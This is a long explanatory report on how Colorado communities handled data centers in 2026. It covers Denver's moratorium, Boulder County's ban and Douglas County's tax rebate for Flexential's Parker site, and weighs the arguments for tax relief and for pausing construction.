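# Colorado Communities and Data Centers in 2026: Moratoria, Bans and Tax Breaks

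## What a data center is, and who decides whether one is built in Colorado

In 2026 Colorado's local governments took opposite positions on data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind websites, card payments and artificial intelligence (AI). Denver halted new ones in May, and neighboring Aurora followed in November with a moratorium that runs through September 2027 (Harford, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, 2026). On August 11, the commissioners of Douglas County, south of Denver, agreed to return an estimated $19 million in tax over 35 years to Flexential. The company is building a data center in the town of Parker (KOAA, *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center*, 2026).

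A data center is a building or room whose main purpose is to house computer servers, with the power and cooling they need. It may be one room in a company's office or a campus of millions of square feet, as Wilson (2026) notes in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*. Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment*, a memo from the state legislature's nonpartisan research staff, sort data centers mainly by who owns them and what they are for. An enterprise data center belongs to the company that uses it. A colocation data center rents space to organizations that lack the room or staff to run their own. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services sell computing over the internet, sometimes from small "edge" sites close to users, which cut delay. Hyperscale data centers are the very large campuses, usually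 built for a major cloud or AI company. Flexential's Parker building is a colocation site, and that is the usual Colorado type: most of the state's data centers are speculative projects whose developers lease out the server time, the energy analyst Howard Geller told Booth (2026), in *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*

AI has increased how much electricity data centers need. Vilonen and colleagues date the rise to 2017, when operators began installing servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI work because they carry out many calculations in parallel. Data centers used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that the share would reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The servers turn that electricity into heat, and many data centers use water to remove it, so both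 cooling and water use come up in local debates.

### Size in megawatts

Companies and governments usually give a data center's size in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW; 1 MW is 1,000 kW), because two buildings with the same floor area can draw very different amounts of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, a 2026 policy memo, equates 100 MW with the electricity use of about 105,000 Colorado households. That figure assumes the data center runs at full capacity all year, so it is best read as an upper limit.

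The smallest data centers are server rooms. Boulder County's commissioners voted in November 2026 to ban data centers above 50 kW, VandenEinde reported in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (2026). By the Federation's ratio, about 50 households use that much power. According to Flexential's *Denver* page for the site, the Parker building will have 249,000 square feet and 22.5 MW, which is as much power as up to about 24,000 households use. Flexential is offering the first 9 MW from the second quarter of 2027. CoreSite is building a campus in north Denver that needs about 18 MW for its first phase and would draw 65 to 75 MW when complete, Booth reports.

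Hyperscale data centers start at roughly 100 MW. According to a news report reposted on a blog as *more shit comin* (2025), the 177 MW campus that the operator QTS is building in Aurora will, when finished, be the largest single customer of Xcel Energy, the utility that serves Denver. Elsewhere in the country, a single site can exceed 1,000 MW.

A data center's quoted capacity can mean the power drawn by the whole building or only by its computers. The building's total draw equals the computers' draw multiplied by its power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total power to computing power. With a ratio of 1.3, for instance, 22.5 MW of computing would need about 29 MW from the grid.

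### How many Colorado has

Published counts of Colorado's data centers range from 49 locations in one industry directory, Inflect's *Data Centers in Colorado*, to 88 in another, Baxtel's *Colorado (CO) Data Center Market*. Most officials and reporters use a number close to 60. Vilonen and colleagues gave 57 in February 2026, and McHugh (2026) gave 60 in September in *Data Centers*, a newsletter article for the Colorado Municipal League. The Federation of American Scientists counted 68 in operation as of June, plus 17 proposed or under development.

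Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one data center. Data Center Map's *Denver Data Centers*, a page from the directory McHugh used, has 46 entries. Five of them share one address, 910 15th Street, where the directory lists the building and several companies inside it separately. Unfinished projects also complicate the count, since the directory includes the Parker site, *Flexential Denver*, which it marks as under construction.

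The often repeated figure of about 50 data centers in Denver almost certainly covers the whole metropolitan area. A Denver council member used it during the May debate, and Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* repeated it for the city in August. But only 17 of the 46 entries on the Denver page have a Denver address, and those 17 are at 11 separate locations. Most of the others are in suburbs such as Englewood, Aurora and Thornton, where Denver's moratorium does not apply.

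Sources also disagree on how many hyperscale data centers Colorado has. Wilson wrote in August 2026 that the QTS campus was the only one. The Federation of American Scientists counted none in operation and five proposed or under construction. Both can be right if the Federation did not count QTS as operating because the campus has not reached full size, which seems the most likely explanation.

Counting buildings gives a poor sense of what is at stake. Baxtel puts the combined capacity of its 88 Colorado facilities at 384 MW, while the Federation's five hyperscale projects would total 1,977 MW, about five times as much. New projects may also be in more rural places. All but one of the 60 data centers in McHugh's count are on the Front Range, the urban corridor along the eastern edge of the Rocky Mountains, but McHugh cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than two-thirds of the data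 centers now planned nationally will be in rural areas. If Colorado follows that pattern, small towns and county commissions would have to make many of the decisions.

### Who holds which power

A city or town zones the land inside its limits, and a county zones unincorporated land, which is outside any city or town. Denver and Broomfield are each a city and a county under one government. A local government can use its zoning code to allow data centers in some districts, require a hearing for each proposal, or exclude them. Weld County, north of Denver, combined these methods in April 2026. *Data Centers in Colorado*, an overview by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes a site plan review in two of the county's industrial zones, a special review in a third, and a prohibition on agricultural land.

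Cities and counties can each zone only the land in their own jurisdiction. Boulder County's 50 kW limit, for example, does not apply in the city of Longmont, where the council adopted a much higher cap in June.

Electricity follows different lines on the map. O'Connor (2026), in *Colorado Electricity Generation, Transmission, Distribution, and Regulation*, describes three kinds of retail utility:

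| Kind of utility | Examples | Who oversees its rates |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | Xcel Energy, Black Hills Energy | The Public Utilities Commission, three members whom the governor appoints |
| Rural electric cooperative | CORE Electric Cooperative | A board that the cooperative's members elect |
| Municipal | Colorado Springs, Fort Collins | The city council or a utility board |

Who protects other customers from a data center's costs depends on which utility serves the site. For a project on Xcel's system, the commission must approve the rates and reviews the utility's plans for new infrastructure. It has no such authority over CORE, which supplies Parker. A utility's willingness to serve a project can also affect the zoning decision. Weld County requires applicants to submit a "will serve" letter for electricity, along with proof of water.

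The legislature can set statewide rules on energy, water, reporting or taxes. It considered two competing data center bills in 2026 and passed neither, which left most decisions to local governments.

In Parker, different bodies hold these powers. The town approved the building, CORE will deliver the electricity, and Douglas County's commissioners voted only on a tax rebate. Rejecting it would not have undone the town's approval. Under Section 30-11-123 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a county may negotiate a payment or credit with a company that opens a business facility there, but the yearly amount cannot exceed the county's tax on the equipment at that facility. The agreement can last at most 35 years (ten if made before August 2014), and Douglas County chose the maximum. The county must inform the town of the negotiations, but the statute does not require the town's consent.

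Parker has a matching power over its own share of the tax, under Section 31-15-903 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. The county cannot use that power on the town's behalf. Flexential will therefore still pay the town and the school district tax on its equipment, KOAA reports, as well as the full property tax on its land and building.

### The taxes and fees at issue

Four sources of public money come up in these debates. The most familiar is the property tax on land and buildings. The second is the business personal property tax, which applies to equipment such as servers, machinery and furniture. It is part of the general property tax, according to *Business Personal Property Tax* (Hansen, 2024), another legislative staff memo, although Coloradans tend to discuss it as a separate tax. Companies declare their equipment every year. In Douglas County, a business with equipment worth $56,000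 or less owes no tax on it, according to the Douglas County Assessor's Office's *Business Personal Property* page. A data center's servers are worth far more than that.

The calculation has two steps. The assessor takes a fraction of the equipment's actual value, which falls as the equipment ages, to get the assessed value. That fraction is 26 percent for 2026 and is scheduled to be 25 percent from 2027. Each local government then applies its mill levy, a rate in dollars per $1,000 of assessed value. Hansen estimates what equipment of all kinds yielded in Douglas County in 2023, on an assessed value of $665.7 million. Dividing the revenue by that value gives an average rate for each group of recipients, and from the rate one can work out the tax on $1 million of equipment in 2027:

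| Recipient | Revenue in 2023 | Average mill levy | Tax on $1 million of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | $13.2 million | 19.8 | about $5,000 |
| School districts | $30.6 million | 46.0 | about $11,500 |
| Other districts, including towns | $25.1 million | 37.7 | about $9,400 |
| Total | $68.9 million | 103.5 | about $25,900 |

Levies vary by address, so Flexential's bill will not match these countywide averages, but the averages do give the proportions. The county can return only its own share, about 19 cents of each dollar of tax on equipment.

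Sales and use tax works differently, because a company pays it once on each purchase. Sales tax applies to goods at the point of sale, and use tax applies to goods bought without local sales tax and then brought in for use. The state and many cities collect both. An exemption can be worth a great deal to a data center operator, since servers are expensive and wear out or become outdated within years. One of the failed 2026 bills would have waived the state's portion for up to 20 years, with a possible ten-year extension. Cities decide separately about their own portions. Council member Alison Coombs pointed out in Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances* (2026) that Aurora's council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive that comes before it.

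The last source is the franchise fee, which a town collects through electricity bills in return for letting the utility run its lines along public streets. The fee is usually a percentage of what customers spend on power, so a large data center can bring a town steady income even if it employs few people.

### Moratoria and bans

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a type of building. Local governments usually pass one to give themselves time to write rules. Denver's lasts one year, until May 21, 2027. Monument and Palmer Lake chose six months, while Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, chose five years. Governments can extend a moratorium, as Larimer County did twice in 2026, first to August and then to February 2027. By the end of November, at least 18 Colorado cities and towns had passed one, according to the Municipal League's count in Focal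 News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). The league's September 1 list had eight.

A ban goes into the land use code and has no end date, although a later council or commission can repeal it. A moratorium can lead to a ban, as it did in Boulder County, which imposed a six-month moratorium in June and replaced it in November with the 50 kW limit.

Moratoria usually exempt existing data centers and projects that already have permits. CoreSite's north Denver campus did much to prompt the city's moratorium, but construction there continues because the company had its permits before the council voted. Many rules also exempt small facilities. Broomfield's moratorium starts at 10 MW, which covers a building the size of Flexential's but not a company's server room. Logan County, in the state's northeast corner, applies its special permit rules from 1 MW. Where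 a town sets no threshold, which facilities are covered depends largely on how it defines a data center. In Woodland Park, a city west of Colorado Springs, council member Catharine Nakai warned in July that a careless ordinance could stop a Walmart or a Safeway from having a server room.

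## The case for tax relief in Douglas County

Flexential already had land, zoning and a building under construction when Douglas County's commissioners voted on its taxes in August 2026. The remaining question was whether the county should tax the equipment inside the building, and the commissioners defended the rebate mainly by criticizing the tax itself.

### How the project reached Parker

The data center first appeared publicly in 2021, on the Town of Parker's online development map. In January 2024 the planning commission voted for it unanimously, and nobody spoke against it. In February the town council rezoned the site with a data center overlay, a layer of rules added to the ordinary zoning.

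The Parker building would be Flexential's fifth and largest data center around Denver and would raise its capacity there from about 27 MW to 49.4 MW, according to CommercialSearch's *Flexential Eyes New Denver Data Center*. Flexential planned to break ground in the second quarter of 2025 and open in 2026. The target opening date is now January 2027, and PCL Construction, the main contractor, puts the cost of the building at $192 million, as Boyd reports in *250K-SF Denver-Area Data Center to Open Early Next Year*.

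Kiera Sheehan wrote in Complete Colorado's *Local policy patchwork adds to Colorado’s data center dilemma* that many residents learned of the project only in 2026. Sheehan opposes local moratoria and wants Colorado to compete for data centers, but she criticized the town, calling the online map "hardly a robust form of community engagement."

The silence at the 2024 hearing is therefore weak evidence that Parker's residents accepted the project, since neighbors may have stayed away because they had not heard of the hearing. At least some would probably have objected. The petition *Stop the Flexential data center in Parker, Colorado* complains that the site is less than half a mile from homes, preschools and the Denver Broncos' training center. When KOAA asked the town why it thought data centers were good for the community while other places were pausing them, town staff referred the reporter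 to an FAQ page.

The county was considering a rebate by early 2025. Douglas County's motion log shows that on March 4 the commissioners voted 3–0 to have staff proceed with an incentive agreement for Flexential and bring it to the April 8 business meeting. The log has no entries for April 8. It is unclear whether the commissioners took up the agreement that day, or why it was before them 16 months later.

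Governments often defend tax breaks as a way to win investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. Parker had rezoned the land a year before the commissioners gave staff direction. That direction may still have encouraged Flexential to start building, since the company planned to break ground within months. The final approval in August 2026 came too late to do so, because the building was by then about five months from its planned opening.

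### The vote on August 11

The rebate was originally on the consent agenda, the list of routine items that a board approves together without discussion. Commissioner Kevin Van Winkle moved it to the regular agenda so that the commissioners and the public could comment. All three commissioners voted yes: Van Winkle, George Teal and Abe Laydon, who took part by video.

The county will return all of its own tax on Flexential's equipment, an estimated $19 million over 35 years, or about $540,000 a year on average. The county has not promised a fixed sum, and the total will depend on how much equipment Flexential installs, how fast it loses value and how often the company replaces it. The town and the schools keep their shares of the equipment tax, and Van Winkle stressed that the company "will still be paying 100% of their property taxes," by which he meant the tax on its land and building.

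Residents also raised objections unrelated to tax. Gail McDonnell of Castle Rock, the county seat, predicted higher electricity and water bills, more noise and lower property values. Jack Faunce, Flexential's vice president of procurement, replied that the cooling system recirculates its water, that the company was paying for the grid work it needed, and that the building would be quieter than city traffic when its generators were off.

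Falgun Pathak, who lives near the site, wanted to be sure the county would not put homeowners at a disadvantage. His worry has some basis in the Colorado Revised Statutes. A county that grants these credits may raise its property tax levy above the usual state limit by as much as the credits cost, so other taxpayers could end up replacing the money. But KOAA reported no plan to do this, and Douglas County says its board cut the levy by 3.679 mills in 2024, nearly a fifth of the county's levy, and returned $37.8 million to property taxpayers.

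### The objection to taxing equipment every year

All three commissioners said they disliked the business personal property tax. Van Winkle gave the example of a company that buys a chair. It pays sales tax on the purchase, then property tax every year for as long as the chair holds value, so the owner is "taxed again and again and again and again." Laydon said the tax "impedes business."

The Douglas County Assessor's Office exempts stand-alone equipment that cost less than $350, such as a cheap chair. But the argument for tax relief fits data centers well because operators replace servers so often. Each replacement is subject to sales tax again, and the equipment rarely gets old enough for the property tax on it to become small. By contrast, a workshop that keeps the same machines for 20 years pays less property tax as they lose value.

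Van Winkle's complaint about yearly taxation could also apply to houses, since homeowners pay property tax every year on something they have already bought. But home buyers do not pay sales tax on the house, so his objection is stronger if it is that equipment owners pay both taxes. Joe Lugo, a Parker resident who opposed the rebate, made that argument before the meeting, telling KOAA that the tax was a "double tax on certain things, especially for small businesses."

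Doug Chestnut, who spoke against the rebate at the meeting, also opposed the tax. "You're charging everybody else in this county the same thing," he told the commissioners. He and Lugo agreed with the commissioners that the tax was bad for businesses, but they opposed the rebate for Flexential because other businesses would still have to pay the tax.

Other counties have given relief to all businesses at once. El Paso County, which includes Colorado Springs, has credited its share of the tax to every business, from restaurants to manufacturers, since 2000, according to the county's *About the Program*. The credit appears on each company's tax statement. Jefferson County, west of Denver, eliminated the portion that went to its general fund but kept the tax for other funds, according to Jeffco EDC's *Business Personal Property Tax Elimination Summary* (2022).

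Douglas County's commissioners have exempted the first $100,000 of each business's equipment from the county's general tax, a partial exemption they renew each year, according to the county's *Business personal property declarations due April 15, 2024*. At the average rates for 2027, that would save a business only about $500 a year at most, but a business with $100,000 of equipment or less would owe no general county tax on it. The businesses in Chestnut's position are mainly those that own more than $100,000 of equipment and have no rebate.

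Cost may be one reason why the county has not abolished the tax on all equipment. Its share of that tax came to about $13.2 million in 2023, roughly 24 times the average yearly value of Flexential's rebate. The board has been willing to give up large sums, though, and its 2024 tax cut returned almost three times that $13.2 million in a single year. In their reported remarks, the commissioners do not explain why they prefer to give relief one company at a time.

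### Whether every business that asks gets relief

Teal answered the charge of unfairness by saying he would vote for a 100 percent credit for any company that applied, large or small: "If they're a business in Douglas County, they will get that credit." Laydon said the county had always granted such requests. On this view, turning Flexential down would have singled it out for running a data center, and other companies pay the tax only because they have not asked for relief.

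Part of this claim can be checked against county documents. The largest requests in them came from another data center company, EdgeConneX, which owns a building at 8451 Highfield Parkway. In November 2019 the county agreed to rebate all of the company's equipment tax for ten years. The building was still vacant in January 2024, when a company representative asked for the longest extension the county could give. EdgeConneX planned to spend about $170 million to turn the shell into a working data center if it could sign customers. Two prospective tenants would bring about $1 billion of their own equipment.

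In a March memo, staff at Douglas County (2024) estimated what the three rebates would be worth. They also drafted a letter for Teal, the board's chair, to sign. It offered the tenants rebates of 100 percent for up to 35 years and a waiver of some permit and inspection fees. The offer was subject to a later board vote.

Lakewood Electric, an electrical contractor with 42 employees at its new premises in Castle Rock, stood to receive much less. It asked for relief for as long as the county would allow. In October 2024, county staff advised the commissioners that the company was eligible and estimated that the rebate would total $8,771 over ten years (Douglas County, 2024).

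| Applicant | Date | Estimated rebate | Action on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeConneX | November 2019 | No figure given | Ten-year agreement |
| EdgeConneX, extension | March 2024 | $6.8 million | Request went to the board |
| EdgeConneX tenant A | March 2024 | $65.2 million over 35 years | Draft letter of support |
| EdgeConneX tenant B | March 2024 | $16.3 million over 35 years | Draft letter of support |
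| Lakewood Electric | October 2024 | $8,771 over ten years | Staff found it eligible |
| Safran Defense & Space | March 2025 | No figure given | 3–0 to proceed with an agreement |
| Flexential | August 2026 | $19 million over 35 years | Unanimous approval |

The table contains no refusals, and the applicants range from a small contractor to tenants with hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment, which fits what Teal and Laydon said. Lakewood Electric's case supports them especially well because other counties can be stricter about size. Mesa County, in western Colorado, describes the same kind of incentive as being for employers that invest at least $1 million in equipment and create at least one full-time job. Lakewood Electric expected to own $200,000 of equipment at first and $330,000 after ten years.

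But the table is not a complete list of requests, and a refusal might be hard to find. Douglas County's agenda for a January 26 work session (2026) lists two incentive requests, and its agenda for March 3 (2026) lists another. Neither agenda names a company, and both allow the discussion to take place in executive session, which is closed to the public. The January discussion did not go ahead as planned. One commissioner was absent, and the other two postponed the main items, according to the county's *Motion & Action Log* (2026).

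The county's written policy is also more cautious than Teal. According to its *Economic Development* page, Douglas County offers incentives "on a case-by-case basis," with the board's approval. In 2024 the Douglas County Economic Development Corporation proposed the *Douglas County Business & Development Incentive Program*, under which approving one application would have set no precedent for the next. The county could also have rejected applications with too little information. For the equipment tax rebate, though, the only criterion the proposal listed was applying to the board.

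State law is a more serious problem for Teal's promise. Section 30-11-123 covers a company that establishes a new facility and, with some conditions, one that expands. A company doing neither can get a credit only if it might leave Colorado. It must prove to the county, with documents, that there is a substantial risk it will relocate, name at least one other state it is considering, and explain why it might move. The commissioners must then approve the credit at a public hearing.

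A machine shop that has been in Castle Rock for 20 years and plans to stay there at its present size would not qualify under this section for the tax relief the commissioners gave Flexential. El Paso County's credit is available to such businesses, which suggests that Douglas County could help them too, but it would need a general measure to do so.

Judging by the record, Douglas County seems to usually grant tax relief to new and growing businesses that ask for it. Flexential, with a new building, fits that practice, so the commissioners have good grounds for saying they did not single it out for a favor. Chestnut's objection still holds for established businesses, some of which cannot get the rebate no matter how willing Teal is to vote for it.

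### Sixteen jobs and 35 years

Lugo instead complained that the county would get too little in return. "This corporation is getting 19 million for providing 16 jobs," he said, and Flexential confirmed the number of jobs to KOAA. He compared the deal with one he thought was fantastic, in which the grocery company Kroger, by his recollection, received about $3 million and provided 250 jobs at a King Soopers store.

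If the rebate exists to correct a bad tax, the number of jobs hardly matters, and a company with 16 employees has as good a claim to relief as one with 250. This follows from the commissioners' reasoning and is consistent with Teal's promise to companies of any size.

In the opening declaration of the law behind the rebate, the legislature justifies these incentives differently, as a way to attract and keep private enterprise, which in turn creates jobs. Douglas County's staff put even more weight on jobs. In both 2024 memos they quoted the statute as saying that the state's welfare depends on the "attraction, creation and retention of jobs," a phrase that is not in its current text. But they treated a company as eligible if it either created jobs or undertook a capital improvement project. Flexential's building meets the second condition, and Section 30-11-123 sets no minimum number of jobs.

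The county's economic development corporation proposed paying directly for jobs. Its 2024 program offered $5,000 for each new job that paid more than $60,000, or $6,000 in favored industries such as aerospace and health care. At the basic rate, 16 jobs would have qualified for $80,000. The program was for unincorporated areas, so it would not have covered the Parker site, but it suggests roughly how much the county's advisers thought a new job was worth.

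Douglas County has also attached conditions to other tax relief. A program for child care providers returns 75 percent of the county tax on their real estate and equipment, and up to 100 percent if they care for infants and toddlers. The county requires providers to have a license in good standing and to spend the money on approved purposes, such as keeping staff or improving the building. When the commissioners discussed the plan in August 2025, the estimated cost was $800,000 a year for 58 commercial providers and many home-based ones. KOAA's account of the Flexential rebate mentions no such conditions.

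Lugo also asked why the agreement should last 35 years, far beyond the terms of the commissioners who approved it. "Why isn't it five years?" he said. He was not at the meeting, and KOAA reported no answer to his question.

The county did not have to use the full term that state law allows. Its 2019 agreement with EdgeConneX was for ten years, although state law already allowed 35. A ten-year agreement with Flexential would have let a later board see how many people the data center employed and how it had affected the neighborhood before deciding whether to renew.

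The commissioners could reply that a bad tax will still be bad after ten years. Companies also want to know their costs in advance. EdgeConneX's representative told the county that the company needed to "set reliable expectations" with prospective customers, who were comparing taxes in several places. Both are reasonable arguments for a long agreement, but it would leave later boards less freedom to respond if the tax, the county's finances or the data center business changes. The statute has no procedure for reopening an agreement.

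The county may also give back more than $19 million at the Parker site. In a colocation building, tenants often own the servers. EdgeConneX's prospective tenants would have needed separate rebate agreements, which accounted for $81.5 million of the $88.3 million staff estimated for the whole site. If Flexential's customers bring their own equipment and the current estimate covers only the company's, those customers could apply for their own rebates. Teal has already said how he would vote. The county would still give up tax only on equipment that arrived.

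### Competition with other places

EdgeConneX's representative wrote that both of its prospective tenants were considering sites outside Colorado and that a tax exemption would be very important to their decisions. The commissioners did not make this argument in their reported remarks on August 11, but Sheehan makes a similar one, that Colorado is losing data centers to Wyoming. If EdgeConneX and Sheehan are right, a county that insists on the full tax may collect nothing, because the equipment will go somewhere else.

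Such warnings are hard to assess. A company that wants a tax break has reason to emphasize its other options. Colorado law requires proof only when an existing business threatens to leave, so a company planning a new facility does not have to show that it would otherwise build in another state. The progress of Flexential's building makes the argument less convincing. The company could still have put some of its equipment elsewhere, but it was unlikely to abandon a $192 million data center over an average of $540,000 a year.

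The wish to compete explains some of the county's wider policy. In December 2025 the commissioners passed a resolution promising to speed up permits, remove duplicate regulations and identify sites ready for new employers. Teal said it would make the county "more competitive," according to Douglas County's *Heading into 2026, Commissioners reaffirm commitment to business community* (2025). In March 2026 the commissioners also voted to oppose Senate Bill 102, which would have made data center operators pay the energy costs they cause. The county's log records no reason for the vote, and the bill also contained carbon reduction goals that the board may have disliked.

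The Denver Gazette's editorial board supported the Parker project in an editorial that Flexential dates to August 11, the day of the vote. According to Flexential's summary, *Denver Gazette* (2026), the board praised the closed-loop cooling and the company's willingness to fund its power infrastructure, concluded that data centers can be good neighbors, and recommended Douglas County's approach to other communities. Flexential had an interest in choosing the most favorable points, but even those concern how the building will operate, so a reader could accept them all and still think the county should tax the servers.

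## The case for a pause in Denver and other communities

Parker held a public hearing on Flexential's building in 2024, though nobody came to object. Denver held no hearing on the data center that CoreSite is building in Elyria-Swansea, a neighborhood north of downtown. Residents fought the project for about a year, and the dispute led the city council to halt new data centers in May 2026.

### How CoreSite got a permit without a council vote

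The building is at 4900 Race Street, on the site of a former concrete plant. Denver's zoning code had no category for data centers, so city planners approved the building as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General," according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). That is a use by right in a general industrial zone, so an owner whose plans meet the written standards is entitled to a permit. The planning board and the council did not vote, and the code did not require CoreSite to meet the neighbors first.

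The category suits a warehouse better than an 18 MW building with 14 diesel generators. Council member Kevin Flynn said the category "really doesn't speak to what this facility is" (The Gazette, *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*, 2026). Planners reviewing a warehouse have little reason to ask about cooling water needs or nighttime noise, and residents later raised both questions.

It is less clear how much the council knew. State Senator Julie Gonzales, who represents the neighborhood, complained in March that "even local council members had no idea what was taking place" (Oldham, 2026, *As states spend millions to woo data centers*). But CoreSite had asked the city for a $9 million tax incentive in October 2024, and Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to residents in May 2026 for not stopping the data center then. So at least some members had heard of it long before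 the city proposed a pause. Refusing the incentive might not have stopped construction, because the permit did not depend on the council.

### What the neighbors asked for

The region's two busiest highways cut through Elyria-Swansea and neighboring Globeville, and an oil refinery is nearby. Industry and commerce occupy more than two-thirds of the land, compared with a third in Denver as a whole. Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the GES (Globeville and Elyria-Swansea) Coalition, told Oldham that he and his younger brother have asthma. He worries about exhaust from the backup generators, which are across the street from affordable housing, a park and a health clinic.

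The coalition presented CoreSite with a Good Neighbor Proposal signed by 215 people living near the site. It asked the company to disclose how much energy and water it would need, measure the pollution it emitted, and use cleaner generators. It also asked for an independent health study covering emissions, noise, traffic, water use and emergency plans. CoreSite could have met all of these demands and still opened the data center. Some residents wanted more, including Alessandra Chavira, who told Denver7 that the best outcome would be to shut the data center down and use the building for something that benefits the neighborhood.

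The coalition wanted the proposal to be binding. In a petition quoted by The Colorado Sun, it argued that a company could not call itself a good neighbor if it offered only "PR, voluntary promises, or private conversations." But the residents had little leverage, because CoreSite already had its permit and could reject any term it disliked. A developer that still needs a council vote has a reason to reach terms with the neighbors first.

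CoreSite says it began talking with the community in June 2024, but its staff did not attend when hundreds of residents met about the project in late February 2026. Megan Ruszkowski, a spokesperson, cited their safety and said the company wanted a binding agreement too, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). By April the two sides had begun city-sponsored mediation. The generators the state had approved by then were not the cleaner ones residents had requested.

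### A unanimous vote for different reasons

Mayor Mike Johnston and several council members announced the moratorium plan on February 23, the day before that meeting, but their aims differed. "We think we need to build more data centers," Johnston said on a podcast three days later, adding that the city needed a framework for how, when and where to build them. Council member Paul Kashmann, one of the three sponsors, acknowledged "distance between the mayor's view and mine." He also blamed the city for the dispute, telling a council committee in March that Denver had not done enough to regulate in advance.

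Nearly 60 people signed up to speak at the May 18 hearing. Jesus Loaiza asked the council to pass a ban instead of a moratorium. Representatives of the electricians' and pipefitters' unions described the work that data centers bring their members. The Downtown Denver Partnership, a business group, took no side on the bill but called it reasonable to study the effects before writing rules.

All the council members present voted yes, including Flor Alvidrez, who doubted the plan. She said she had seen the administration set up task forces before and that none had "ever worked out," but she wanted at least to prevent more construction in the meantime. A member who hopes for a ban and a mayor who wants more data centers can both support a pause because they don't have to settle their disagreement until the council votes on permanent rules.

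### What the ordinance stops

Council Bill 26-0431 took effect on May 21. Until it expires, Denver may not accept, process or approve data center zoning permits, site development plans or amendments to them. The ban on applications covers projects whose proposed primary use is a data center, so a hospital or bank should still be able to have a server room. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the ban also excludes facilities that mainly serve communications or telecommunications.

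CoreSite's exemption covers only its current building, and the company cannot get permits for the two others it plans on the same campus. The moratorium ends after a year or when Denver adopts data center rules, whichever comes first, according to Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*.

The ordinance has probably delayed very little construction so far. Ruszkowski told Oldham that CoreSite would build the other two only if customers wanted the space, probably not before the 2030s. City officials said in February that they knew of no other data centers planned in Denver. The pause therefore does the industry little harm for now, but most of the benefit to residents depends on the rules that follow.

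### The working group and its deadline

The ordinance calls for a working group to study data centers and recommend rules for them. Its subjects include water, noise, air quality and where data centers should go, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. A city presentation also lists energy use and cooling systems. The city is spending $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund on the process and has hired two outside firms to run it.

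Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium* lists the planned seats:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Community members | 7 |
| City departments (ex officio) | 7 |
| City council | 3 |
| Advocacy groups | 3 |
| Utilities | 2 |
| Unions | 2 |
| Data center industry | 1 |
| Subject matter expert | 1 |

*Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (Booth and Lenz, 2026) reports that the city announced the group's 26 members on October 7, almost five months into the one-year pause. Espino had already called the delay "really shameful" in August, when the city was still taking applications. He also objected that the mayor's office and council members would choose among the applicants.

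The city expects recommendations by May 2027 and a council debate on a package of rules that summer, but the moratorium ends on May 21. Unless the council extends it, the old code could apply again for weeks or months, and a developer could apply to build in an industrial zone by right. On the current timetable, an extension will almost certainly be necessary. The mayor's office and the sponsors agree that they should extend the deadline if it is, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*.

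In Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*, Johnston said the city could extend the moratorium, restrict construction dramatically or allow no more data centers. Council member Stacie Gilmore, who represents northeast Denver, already favors a ban, Westword reports.

### Why pause before writing rules

The argument for a pause starts with zoning codes that do not define data centers. Under such a code, planners have to fit each proposal into an older category, which may entitle the developer to a permit. Denver shares this problem with other communities. Jefferson County's commissioners said that the closest definition in their code was almost 50 years old. According to city figures that Denver7 cited in May, 71 percent of Colorado cities have no rules specifically for data centers.

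If a local government kept accepting applications while it wrote new rules, developers who expected stricter standards would have a reason to hurry and try to get permits under the old ones. The more seriously the government took the new rules, the stronger that incentive would be.

Approving a data center is also harder to reverse than delaying one. If Denver waits a year and finds that data centers cause few problems for their neighbors, it has lost a year of construction, but a building that it approves and later regrets will stay for a long time. Sandoval and other council members said in May that they regretted allowing CoreSite's project, but they still exempted it, partly because the building was nearly finished.

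Council member Darrell Watson, whose district includes the site, has said Denver will hold CoreSite's building to any new regulations. That may be possible for noise limits or rules on when a company can test its generators. Applying new limits on location or size to a finished building would be much harder, so timing matters most for those limits.

The last part of the argument is that good rules take time, and Colorado offers some evidence. Logan County adopted a 180-day moratorium on October 21, 2025, while a developer was considering a data center of nearly 2,000 MW in the area. Its permanent rules took effect about four months later, on February 17, 2026, according to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. The county then lifted the pause. Officials still expected a proposal for a data center worth as much as $15 billion on land now used mainly for winter wheat, according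 to the Pagosa Daily Post's *BIG PIVOTS*. Boulder County took about five months to go from a pause to permanent limits.

Larimer County has been slower. Its 30-day moratorium has been extended twice and will last about 13 months in total, according to the county's project page. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from a research group that supports moratoriums, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. These cases suggest that six months to a year is reasonable. They do not justify a five-year moratorium like Lochbuie's if the only aim is to write a chapter of the zoning code.

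### "Closed for business"

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told Wilson that moratoria discourage investment and signal that a place is "closed for business." He wants local governments to work out reasonable rules with the industry instead. At Denver's hearing, Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation accepted that questions about energy, water and community engagement were legitimate, but said that "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool."

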